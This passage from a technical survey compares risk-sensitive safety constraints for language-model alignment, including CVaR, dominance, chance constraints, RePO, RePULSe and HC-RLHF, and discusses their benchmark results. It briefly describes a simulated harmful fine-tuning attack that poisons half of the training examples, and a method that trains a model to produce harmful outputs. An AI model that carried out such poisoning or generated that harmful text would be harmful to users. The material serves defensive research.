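| CVaR, level 0.9 | 83.2 |

The improvement shrinks as the weights shift toward the tail. If the scales match, Safe RLHF lowered the cost of the worst tenth only about 60% as much as it lowered the overall average. This result, from RAD's own baseline, supports the main criticism of limiting average cost. But the worst tenth still improved a good deal, so Safe RLHF did not behave like the candidate policy in the running example.

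### The trade made by the CVaR model

The CVaR model lowered tail cost further than Safe RLHF did, but its average cost was higher. Both differences are large relative to their spreads. On the common scale, the CVaR model's worst tenth averaged 56.6 lower than Safe RLHF's, while its overall average was 12.5 higher. The other nine tenths must therefore have averaged about 20 higher.

This is mostly a good trade, since raising a cost that is already well below zero does little harm as long as it stays there. The share of safe responses rose from 93% to 97%, so the higher costs in the rest of the distribution did not lead to more unsafe responses overall.

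In RAD's strongest result, the CVaR model does worse than Safe RLHF on average but better on CVaR at level 0.9, so neither model dominates the other at first or second order. Preferring the CVaR model means caring more about the worst tenth of outcomes than about the average, and stochastic dominance was supposed to avoid that kind of choice.

The worst tenth is also a broad tail for a model this safe. Only 3% of the CVaR model's responses had a positive cost, so the cost model considered about 70% of its worst tenth safe, compared with about 30% for Safe RLHF. Part of the reduction in CVaR comes from fewer unsafe responses, but some could come from lower costs for responses that were already safe. Chittepu and colleagues do not report quantiles or tail averages at 0.99 or 0.999, so the results do not show whether the remaining unsafe responses became milder or more extreme.

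### Why the VaR model did badly

The VaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and did no better on VaR itself. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the higher average to the fact that VaR depends on only one part of the distribution. That explains the average, but not why VaR failed to improve.

The scale of the weights probably contributed to the unstable runs and the loss of helpfulness. If the Gaussian curve that approximates VaR has a peak of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its total weight is only about 0.21. This fits the evaluation, where the VaR model improved on the reference policy by 73.06 without weights and by 17.59 with them. If training used the same curve, a threshold of 10 was equivalent to about 47 with normalized weights. The multiplier would then have kept rising while the model fell short of a threshold it might never reach, which could explain both problems.

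### Helpfulness

RAD models usually earned a higher reward than the reference policy on the same prompt. The uniform, Wang, power and exponential models had reward win rates similar to Safe RLHF's, while the VaR, CVaR and linear models had lower ones. Chittepu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that may suit medical or legal applications.

The CVaR model scored somewhat lower on reward but produced fewer unsafe responses. The linear and VaR models also scored lower on reward, but without a clear safety gain on the BeaverTails test. The exponential, power and Wang models look better, since about 4% of their responses were unsafe instead of 7%, at roughly the same reward.

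Chittepu and colleagues also split the safety results by reward. Among responses that earned less reward than the reference policy's, 61% of Safe RLHF's were safe, compared with 92% of the CVaR model's.

These comparisons do not show how the models handle ordinary requests. The BeaverTails prompts derive from red-teaming, and the researchers did not test for needless refusals. The judge was also the reward model that every method had trained on. A model that became too cautious with harmless questions could be much less useful, and these results would not show it.

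### HarmBench

The cost model that judged safety on BeaverTails was also used in training, so a policy could score well by exploiting the model's mistakes. HarmBench provides a partly independent check because its harmful requests were not used in training and GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons with Safe RLHF that each RAD model won, tied and lost. The lead is the win rate minus the loss rate. Because the three percentages add up to 100, their published spreads determine the spread of the lead. The last column gives the lead over the reference policy.

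| Weighting | Win | Tie | Lose | Lead over Safe RLHF | Lead over reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 30.4 ± 2.0 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 20.7 ± 2.7 | +9.7 ± 4.6 | +56.9 |
| Exponential | 28.0 ± 6.1 | 52.2 ± 7.0 | 19.9 ± 2.2 | +8.1 ± 5.9 | +62.0 |
| VaR | 39.6 ± 10.6 | 28.6 ± 16.8 | 31.8 ± 9.7 | +7.8 ± 11.4 | +63.9 |
| Linear | 34.2 ± 2.8 | 37.0 ± 12.8 | 28.9 ± 13.4 | +5.3 ± 14.5 | +62.9 |
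| CVaR | 28.6 ± 7.8 | 46.5 ± 2.1 | 24.9 ± 6.6 | +3.7 ± 14.3 | +61.5 |
| Wang | 24.7 ± 1.7 | 49.7 ± 7.4 | 25.5 ± 8.1 | −0.8 ± 9.1 | +48.0 |
| Uniform | 38.0 ± 6.9 | 22.2 ± 15.0 | 39.8 ± 8.4 | −1.8 ± 3.4 | +42.0 |

All seven RAD models clearly beat the reference policy, but so did Safe RLHF, which led it by 56.6 points. The uniform and Wang models had smaller leads. GPT-4o-mini rated the uniform model's response more harmful than the reference policy's in 25.1% of comparisons, compared with 11.5% for Safe RLHF.

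Chittepu and colleagues suggest that weighting the tail more heavily makes a model more robust on unfamiliar prompts, and the results give this some support. The uniform weights and the nearly flat Wang weights do slightly worse than Safe RLHF, the linear weights do better, and the power and exponential weights have the largest lead. But the lead falls for CVaR, which puts all its weight on the worst tenth.

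But no lead over Safe RLHF reaches 2.5 times its spread, so the pattern could be chance. The power model comes closest, at about 2.1 times. The CVaR model, which had the clearest advantage on BeaverTails, leads by only 3.7 points here, with a spread of 14.3. The VaR model, which did worst on BeaverTails, has one of the larger leads. A real difference in safety should be more consistent across the two tests.

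Pairwise judging also does not show how often the models gave harmful help. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text, and a standard procedure for measuring the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a model to produce the harmful behaviour. The classifier used to measure this rate agrees with human judgement about as well as GPT-4 does, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). The RAD paper does not report an attack success rate. About half of the exponential model's comparisons with Safe RLHF were ties, which could mean that both models refused or that both gave equally harmful answers.

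### Weighting, optimizer and strictness

RAD's switch from PPO to RLOO could account for some of its advantage over Safe RLHF, because the optimizer can have a large effect. In *Back to Basics*, RLOO with two responses per prompt, the setting RAD uses, won 74.2% of comparisons with reference summaries, while PPO won 67.6%. In a dialogue task with Llama-7B, the win rates were 62.2% for RLOO and 32.0% for PPO. The PPO model's replies in that task averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 58.6 for RLOO, so some of the gap may come from a poor PPO run. *MA-RLHF* (2024) found that RLOO and PPO performed similarly on the same summarization dataset with a different model, Gemma-2B.

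A generally better optimizer could let RAD achieve both higher safety and higher reward. Poorly chosen settings may also have hurt the results of the baseline, Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues took its settings from the original paper, which used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model rather than Qwen2.5-3B. *BSO* (2026) describes Safe RLHF's training as complex and computationally expensive, and a pipeline with several interacting networks is easy to tune badly.

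The uniform RAD model is the closest thing to a control. It uses RLOO, and at matched thresholds its constraint is no stricter than Safe RLHF's. It did no better than Safe RLHF on either safety test, which is some evidence that RLOO alone does not explain the other versions' gains. The evidence is weak because the uniform runs varied so much and because RAD's rank-based bonus differs from Safe RLHF's penalty even with equal weights.

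Comparing RAD models with one another would better isolate the effect of the weighting, since they share an optimizer. The published table gives each model's weighted cost only under its own weights, but Chittepu and colleagues could make the comparison by computing CVaR for every model they already have. If the uniform model's CVaR were close to the CVaR model's, the weighting could not explain the improvement in the tail.

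Training Safe RLHF with RLOO would directly settle the question about the optimizer. The experiment would be easy to run because it only requires replacing RAD's bonus with a penalty proportional to the cost.

Differences in how strict the constraints were might also explain the results. The researchers used a threshold of 10 for every weighting and one limit for Safe RLHF, but the same number can be easy to reach under one set of weights and hard under another. The CVaR model lost reward and gained safety, and Safe RLHF with a limit of −15 or −20 might have done the same. Training each method at several thresholds and comparing safety at equal helpfulness could rule this out. This explanation is less convincing for the exponential, power and Wang models, which were safer than Safe RLHF at about the same reward.

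### Dominance or CVaR

Even if the weighting explains the CVaR model's lower tail, dominance may not have contributed, because a plain limit on CVaR might lower the tail just as much. Chittepu and colleagues did not train a model with such a limit, although CVaR training for language models already existed in RA-RLHF. Liu and colleagues later used RA-RLHF as a baseline.

The most informative experiment would keep RAD's optimizer, models and data and replace only the bonus with the Rockafellar-Uryasev penalty on costs above a threshold. If the resulting model performed as well as RAD's CVaR version, developers could use the simpler constraint. If RAD did better, its rank-based updates would be a more likely explanation than its constraint, since the matched CVaR limit is at least as strict.

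Until someone runs this comparison, the results support a narrower conclusion than the one Chittepu and colleagues draw. They are reasonable evidence that emphasising the worst tenth of costs during training can make that tenth safer, but not that a dominance constraint does this better than a limit on a spectral risk measure.

### Follow-up work

As of October 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated RAD. The original experiments used one small model whose reference policy was unsafe 45% of the time, so it is also unclear whether the weighting helps a model that already refuses most dangerous requests.

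Later papers have used other constraints. In LARA, Chittepu and colleagues cite RAD as a method that retrains the model, but their own method goes back to limiting expected cost. Entesari and Fazlyab tested a different tail-aware constraint on newer models, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and compared it with seven defences against harmful fine-tuning.

Experiments on simulated control tasks have measured more directly how often a limit on the average fails to control the tail. *BCPPO* (2026) reports return, average cost and CVaR separately for 175 trained policies. Of these, 18 met the budget for average cost but had a CVaR above it. Most combinations of method and task did not show this problem. Reporting the same three numbers for every RAD and Safe RLHF model would make the language-model results much easier to judge.

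*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) found substantial tail violations among expected-cost methods and examined when the tail can be controlled. It was controllable in walking and running tasks, where safe episodes were common and still had high returns. In navigation tasks, safe episodes either had low returns or were too rare to reduce the cost of the worst tenth. A similar condition may apply to language models. If the reward model gives a careful refusal a good score, training can lower the tail with little loss of reward, but if it scores compliance much higher, meeting any constraint on the tail will greatly reduce reward.

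## Other constraints: quantiles, failure rates and individual prompts

Some researchers have replaced the limit on average cost with simpler constraints than dominance. Quantile-Guided Alignment sets targets at chosen quantiles, and chance constraints limit how many examples may fail. Rectified Policy Optimization penalizes every unsafe response and doesn't let safe responses offset the penalty.

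### Targets at chosen quantiles

In *Beyond Expectations: Quantile-Guided Alignment for Risk-Calibrated Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) let the user choose a quantile of the score distribution and how much to improve it, for one score or several. For example, the developer of a coding assistant could ask for better security in the worst 5% of programs and leave typical programs as they are.

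The method extends standard RLHF with an augmented reward that enforces these quantile constraints. A limit on a quantile is also a limit on a failure rate. $Q(0.9) \le t$ holds exactly when $P(C > t) \le 0.1$, and that probability is the average of a score that is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise. The Lagrangian argument behind LARA therefore applies. If the user sets thresholds $t_1, \dots, t_m$ on costs $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the augmented reward takes the form

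$$r(x,y) - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_j\,\mathbf{1}\big(c_j(x,y) > t_j\big).$$

The developer can read the current quantiles from sampled responses, subtract the desired improvements to get the thresholds, then search for multipliers at which every failure rate meets its limit. Chittepu and colleagues estimate LARA's single multiplier from a small calibration set. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt exceed the threshold, the limit is 5%, and answers above and below the threshold earn the same reward. The odds of failure must fall from 0.25 to about 0.053, a factor of 4.75. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier must be $0.1 \times \ln 4.75$, or about 0.16.

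This form also avoids the unknown density that complicates quantile gradients, because the failure rate at a fixed threshold has an ordinary policy gradient.

The penalty is the same for every response above the threshold. If a prompt has two harmful responses with costs of 25 and 2,000 and the threshold is 20, the constraint makes both less likely by the same factor. Harmful responses to that prompt become rarer, but the proportion of them that are very harmful stays the same.

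Each additional threshold on the same cost adds a step to the penalty. If thresholds are set at every quantile of the reference policy's cost, the constraints together become first-order dominance. Quantile-Guided Alignment lets the developer enforce only the parts of dominance that matter for an application.

Separate limits on several scores restrict their combination less tightly than they restrict each score. If 5% of programs may be insecure and 5% may be incorrect, up to 10% may have one fault or the other.

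In experiments on conversation and code generation, Wang and colleagues found that quality improved significantly at the targeted tails without a loss in overall performance. This supports the method for the quantiles it targets, but the 0.99 quantile can worsen even when the 0.9 quantile improves. A developer who cares about the far tail would therefore need a target there too.

### Limits on the share of failures

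Entesari and Fazlyab limit a failure rate directly, but in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from fixed example answers. They start with a model that has already had safety training, $\pi_{\theta_0}$, and a set of $n$ prompts $x_i$ with safe answers $y_i$. The degradation on one example is

$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

which is positive if fine-tuning has made the safe answer less likely. A chance constraint requires that at most a share $p$ of the examples degrade by more than $t$:

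$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}(\Delta_i > t) \le p.$$

In the main experiments, $t = 0.1$ and $p = 0.05$ (the paper's $\tau$ and $\alpha$), so at most 5% of the safe answers may lose more than about 10% of their original probability.

The left-hand side jumps whenever an example crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so it gives gradient descent no direction. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the indicator with a function that is never below it. The experiments use a ramp with slope $s$ (the paper's $\beta$):

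$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(1 + s(\Delta_i - t),\, 0\big) \le p.$$

The ramp is at least 1 whenever the threshold is exceeded and is never negative, so its average is at least the share of violations. It has a kink at one point but a usable gradient elsewhere.

With $s = 10$ and $t = 0.1$, the expression inside the maximum simplifies to $10\Delta_i$. The constraint becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (\Delta_i)_+ \le 0.005.$$

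The average positive degradation can be at most 0.005. Setting $b = 0$ in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula then gives

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.95}(\Delta) \le 0 + \frac{0.005}{0.05} = 0.1.$$

The same argument works for any slope $s$. The ramp starts to rise at $b = t - 1/s$ and the constraint limits the average excess over $b$ to $p/s$, so the formula gives a CVaR of at most $b + 1/s = t$ at level $1-p$. Conversely, if that CVaR is below $t$, some slope makes the ramp constraint hold. A developer who chose the best slope would therefore be limiting CVaR.

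The constraint used in training is thus stricter than the original chance constraint, which lets 5% of examples degrade without limit. Under the ramp version, at most 0.5% of examples can degrade by 1 and at most 0.1% by 5. Although Entesari and Fazlyab argue against controlling averages, the constraint they train with still limits an average. Unlike the usual average constraint, it doesn't let examples that improve offset those that get worse.

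They write that common choices of the function emphasise examples near or above the threshold. With their settings, the ramp has the same slope for every example with positive degradation, so a degradation of 0.01 gets as much weight in the gradient as a degradation of 5.

### Entropic risk

An exponential function, $e^{s(\Delta_i - t)}$, would give worse examples more weight. It turns the chance constraint into a limit on the entropic risk, defined for a cost $C$ as

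$$\text{Ent}_s(C) = \frac{1}{s}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{sC}\big].$$

The limit is $\text{Ent}_s(\Delta) \le t + \frac{1}{s}\log p$. At the same settings, the right-hand side is about −0.2, so an unchanged model would fail, and the fine-tuned model would have to make the safe answers about 22% more likely than before. An unchanged model passes the exponential version only if the slope is at least 30.

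Like CVaR, entropic risk is a worst case over reweighted outcomes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives this for an uncertain reward. For costs the result is

$$\text{Ent}_s(C) = \max_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[C] - \frac{1}{s} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)\Big\},$$

where $P$ is the original distribution and the worst $Q$ is proportional to $P e^{sC}$. CVaR caps how much more likely an outcome can become, whereas entropic risk charges a KL penalty for the change and has no cap.

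At $s = 0.1$, the reference policy from the running example has an entropic risk of 4.9 and the candidate has 37.0. If the candidate's worst outcome had a cost of 6,000, the candidate's entropic risk would be about 5,977, so the measure is very sensitive to severity. But doubling every cost can more than double the entropic risk, so the measure is neither coherent nor spectral. It also depends heavily on the cost model's scale, which is least certain for high costs.

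### Correcting the gradient

Let $g(\theta)$ be the ramp average minus $p$, so that the constraint holds when $g \le 0$. Safe RLHF adjusts a multiplier after it observes a violation. Entesari and Fazlyab instead correct each update before applying it. The ordinary direction is $-\nabla L$, where $L$ is the loss on the new task. They choose the nearest direction $d$ that satisfies

$$\nabla g(\theta)^\top d \le -\kappa\, g(\theta).$$

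If $-\nabla L$ already satisfies this, the update does not change. Otherwise, the algorithm subtracts just enough of $\nabla g$:

$$d = -\nabla L - \left(\frac{-\nabla g^\top \nabla L + \kappa g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right)_{\!+} \nabla g.$$

They set $\kappa$ to one over the step size so that, to a first approximation, an update can use up all the remaining slack but no more. Suppose $g$ is −0.02 and the ordinary step would raise it by 0.05. The correction removes 0.03 of that rise, so $g$ ends at about zero. If $g$ is already positive, the update is sized to bring it back to zero in one step.

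The guarantee assumes exact values of $g$ and its gradient. The experiments estimate both from batches of ten safety examples, and a single example with a degradation of 0.05 is enough to bring a batch to the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to the constraint to allow for this noise. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step. A version with a multiplier avoids most of this overhead, but it ended with more harm on two of three tasks in a test on Qwen-3.5-4B.

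### Results under harmful fine-tuning

The experiments simulate an attack. The researchers first train a model on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails. They then train it on 1,000 examples of an ordinary task, half of which they have replaced with harmful answers. The task is classifying film reviews (SST-2), classifying news (AG News) or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Finally, they ask the model 700 new harmful questions, and a classifier scores the responses.

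The table gives the share of harmful responses after the attack. SafeLoRA projects the finished update onto directions associated with safety. During training, AsFT penalizes changes that leave such directions. Antibody changes both the initial safety training and the later fine-tuning, so its fine-tuning starts from a different, safer model.

| Model and task | Aligned model before the attack | No defence | Chance constraint | SafeLoRA | AsFT | Antibody |
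|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 37.1% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 35.8% | 34.8% | 51.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, SST-2 | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 53.1% | 52.9% | 33.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, AG News | 54.6% | 67.2% | 53.6% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 47.0% |

The chance constraint kept harm close to the aligned model's level in all five cases, as intended. On SST-2 with the smaller Qwen model, accuracy was 95.7% with the constraint and 97.3% without a defence.

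Other defences sometimes scored lower on harm than the chance-constrained model. Entesari and Fazlyab say that those with slightly lower harm on GSM8K failed to learn the task. This is fair for the smaller Qwen model, where SafeLoRA and AsFT solved about 14% of the problems and the chance-constrained model solved 26.7%. It does not explain the SST-2 results for Llama, where Antibody had much lower harm and higher accuracy than the chance-constrained model (99.7% against 98.5%). Part of Antibody's advantage comes from its safer starting point.

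The upper tail did not always stay stable either. On SST-2 with the larger Qwen model, the share of harmful responses stayed near the aligned model's, but the 90th percentile of the harm score rose from 0.781 to 0.836. This increase is only slightly larger than the 0.048 spread between runs.

The tolerated share $p$ also gave little control over harm. In a test on the smaller Qwen model, values of $p$ from 1% to 20% led to harmful shares between 30.0% and 32.0%, with no trend. The constraint limits changes in the probability of stored safe answers, while the test measures what the model writes to new questions. When the researchers applied their method to Antibody's safer starting model, the harmful share on SST-2 rose from 20.4% to 37.8%. They conclude that the stored answers did not fully capture the extra safety, and they propose scoring the model's own responses in future work, which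 would be closer to safe RLHF.

### Penalizing every unsafe response

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem with an average limit "safety compensation": safe answers to some prompts pay for unsafe answers to others. They return to the strict requirement that Dai and colleagues had set aside, a cost of at most zero for every response. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), maximizes

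$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)_+\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

"Rectified" refers to the positive part, which counts negative costs as zero. The average positive cost is zero only if the policy never gives an unsafe response. After each batch, $\lambda$ increases by an amount proportional to this average, up to a cap, and it never falls. The candidate policy's average positive cost is 6, so it would raise RePO's multiplier, although it would lower Safe RLHF's.

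A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so it cannot meet the strict requirement if a harmful answer exists. With $\lambda$ capped, RePO therefore penalizes average positive cost. This penalty has the same form as the one from a CVaR limit with the threshold $b$ fixed at zero. If the average positive cost is $m$, CVaR at level 0.9 is at most $10m$.

Which costs can offset each other depends on where the positive part is applied. Suppose one prompt's responses have costs of −30 and 10, another's have costs of 4 and 8, and all four are equally likely. The overall average is −2, so a penalty on its positive part is zero. The two prompts' averages are −10 and 6, so a penalty on the positive part of each is $(0+6)/2 = 3$. RePO takes the positive part of each response's cost, which gives $(0+10+4+8)/4 = 5.5$. Only RePO's penalty prevents safe and unsafe responses to the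 same prompt from offsetting each other.

RePO's algorithm follows the formula loosely. It splits each batch by the sign of the cost, then updates on reward alone for the safe responses and on reward and cost combined for the unsafe ones. The cost part compares each response's cost with a critic's prediction, so it can make an unsafe response with a cost of 5 more likely if the critic predicted 12.

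Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. They used the cost model from training to evaluate one set of responses and GPT-4 to evaluate another, which came largely from different prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
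| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The Alpaca results support the argument about compensation. Safe RLHF and RePO reached similar average costs, but 9.4% of Safe RLHF's responses were unsafe, compared with 3.9% of RePO's. The Llama results are less informative, because RePO's average cost was also much lower and a stricter limit might have helped Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the positive part alone, but for Alpaca they used the publicly released baseline models, which may differ from theirs in other ways. They also report no tail averages, so it is unclear how harmful the remaining unsafe responses were.

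In later work, *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) move the positive part outside the average, using a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit. They state that this enforces safety on average, which they chose because they expect a constraint on every response to make training brittle. Low-cost responses can therefore fully offset high-cost ones. They claim that the violation is at most $\epsilon$ if the penalty weight is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. But two such rewards can differ by $2R_{\max}$, so the worst case requires a weight of $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$.

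Pandit and colleagues also replace the pairwise cost model with a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels. Training a pairwise model on two harmless answers pushes up the cost of one of them, and over many comparisons this can raise a harmless answer's cost above zero. This would affect RePO more than most methods because its penalty starts exactly at zero.

### The constraints on one set of costs

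Suppose ten equally common prompts each get one response. The reference policy has a cost of 20 on the tenth prompt and 0 on the others. The candidate has a cost of 60 on the tenth prompt and −20 on the others. The "moved" policy has its cost of 20 on the first prompt instead of the tenth. The "spread" policy has a cost of 5 on each of the ninth and tenth prompts and 0 on the others. In the row for the chance constraint, the constraint applies to increases in cost.

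| | Reference | Candidate | Moved | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 2 | −12 | 2 | 1 |
| Quantile at level 0.9 | 0 | −20 | 0 | 5 |
| Share of prompts whose cost rose by more than 1 (chance constraint) | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average rise per prompt, with falls counted as zero (ramp version) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average positive cost (RePO) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| CVaR at level 0.9 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
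| Deterioration gap (first-order dominance) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the candidate's worst cost were 6,000, the quantile and the share of failures would stay the same, but the average positive cost would rise to 600 and CVaR to 6,000. The spread policy's unsafe answers are much milder but more frequent, so a limit of 0 on the quantile rejects it, even though its CVaR is only a quarter of the reference policy's. First-order dominance also rejects it, but second-order dominance accepts it.

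The candidate's nine very safe answers lower its average cost but cannot offset the tenth under RePO, the ramp version or CVaR at level 0.9. Unsafe answers can still offset one another. The moved policy fixes one failure and creates another of the same size, and only the two rows that compare the same prompt before and after show the change. Dominance compares costs by rank across all prompts, so the moved policy and the reference policy come out equal.

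CVaR and RePO constraints need no reference policy, although the developer must choose a limit for CVaR and trust the cost model's zero point for RePO. Quantile targets need a starting model only to convert target improvements into thresholds. Dominance constraints and chance constraints on degradation depend on the reference policy throughout. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, the initial safety training raised Llama's share of harmful responses from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the chance constraint then kept it near 78.6%.

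## Estimating and certifying the tail from samples

The constraints described so far treat the cost distribution as known, but a developer sees only a sample of responses. A modest sample usually gives a good estimate of the average cost but may contain no responses from the far tail.

### How many responses the tail needs

If a model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 responses, a test of 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance ($0.9999^{1000}$) of containing none. A test of $n$ responses with no failures still gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The bound is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is approximately $3/n$. For 1,000 responses it is 0.3%, thirty times the true rate in this example.

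| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 responses contain no failure | Clean responses needed for a 95% bound at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 299,572 |

Estimating a rate takes more data than bounding it. To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of its value, a developer needs about a million responses. This figure assumes one response to each of many randomly drawn prompts. Ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts give less information about new prompts than one response to each of 10,000.

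CVaR is also hard to estimate far into the tail. At level 0.999, the estimate from 1,000 responses is the highest cost in the sample. For normally distributed costs, estimating CVaR as precisely as the average cost takes about 4 times as many responses at level 0.9, 21 times as many at 0.99 and 144 times as many at 0.999. Training batches are smaller than 1,000 responses. RAD re-estimates its quantiles at every step, and a batch of 200 responses has only an 18% chance of containing a one-in-a-thousand failure.

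Heavy tails make the estimates worse. Suppose that $P(C > t) = t^{-1.5}$ for every $t \ge 1$, so costs ten times as high are about 32 times as rare. The true CVaR at level 0.999 is 300, but an estimate from 1,000 responses has a median of 128 and is too low 82% of the time. If costs were normally distributed, the median estimate would be only 5% too low. The heavy tail also makes the average cost harder to estimate, because the variance is infinite and the error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root. Making the error ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many responses instead of 100 times as many.

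If the cost has no upper limit, no sample can give a guaranteed bound on its average or CVaR. A response with a cost of a billion that occurs once in a million responses raises the average by 1,000, but a sample of 10,000 responses misses it 99% of the time. A sample can still give a guaranteed bound on the failure rate, because each response counts as at most one failure.

### Training on failures that the policy rarely produces

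Rare failures are also hard to train away. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowers the probability of a bad response directly only when the policy produces it, and this happens less often as training succeeds. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find these responses. Their method, RePULSe, has a target distribution that favours low rewards:

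$$\sigma(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-s\, r(x,y)}.$$

The factor $\pi_\theta$ keeps the search on responses that the current policy could plausibly give, and a larger $s$ (the paper's $\beta$) shifts it toward worse ones. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and RLOO computes the usual update toward higher reward.
2. The second model, called the proposal, answers the same prompts.
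3. The algorithm weights the proposal's answers by the ratio of the target probability to the proposal's own probability, so that the weighted sample approximates the target.
4. The policy update lowers the probability of these answers, and the proposal trains toward the target, which moves as the policy changes.

The combined policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] \;-\; a\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

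where $a$ sets the strength of the second term. If the samples from $\sigma$ were exact, the expectation in that term would equal the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[e^{-s r}]$, which is $s$ times the entropic risk of the negative reward. RePULSe therefore penalizes entropic risk, separately for each prompt, and uses the proposal to estimate the gradient.

Another version of the target keeps only responses with a reward below a threshold $\eta$. The expectation is then the gradient of $\log P(r < \eta)$, so cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01%. In limited tests this version performed worse, possibly because a batch with no responses below the threshold provides no training signal for the proposal.

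Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a case small enough to calculate exactly. DistilGPT2, a very small model, continued the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a list of swear words defined the bad outputs. PPO and RLOO quickly reduced the probability of a bad output but then barely lowered it further. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

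The larger experiments used 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. SmolLM-135M generated up to 20 tokens per answer and Llama-3.2-1B up to 100. An output counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama. Every method drew the same number of samples, so RePULSe, which needs two sets per step, made half as many policy updates. It still achieved a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs, though for SmolLM only where bad outputs were already rare. Results were similar when measured by CVaR. RePULSe also seemed to resist an automated jailbreak attack better, but that test covered only ten prompts.

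RePULSe's advantage depends on training nearly to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer, it fell far behind baselines that had made twice as many updates. A well-aligned starting model might also give the proposal too few failures to learn from. The method also trains a model to produce harmful text, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a capable version could cause serious harm if stolen or released.

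RePULSe trains against rare failures but gives no bound on how many remain. Even if a test of 10,000 responses, the number drawn from each Llama model, found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.03%. A guarantee requires a separate test on data not used in training.

### HC-RLHF and the held-out test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, came before RAD and shares its first author. It splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set. It then trains a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic limit,

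$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K(\delta)\,\hat{S}[C] \le \tau,$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the standard deviation of the sampled costs and $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of returning an unsafe model. The factor $K(\delta)$ is larger for small training batches and small safety sets. The extra margin gives the candidate a better chance of passing the final test, in which it answers the $m$ prompts of the safety set. HC-RLHF returns the model only if

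$$\bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\hat{S}}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau,$$

where $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model. (The algorithm as printed compares the bound with zero instead of $\tau$, which would be too lenient for negative limits.)

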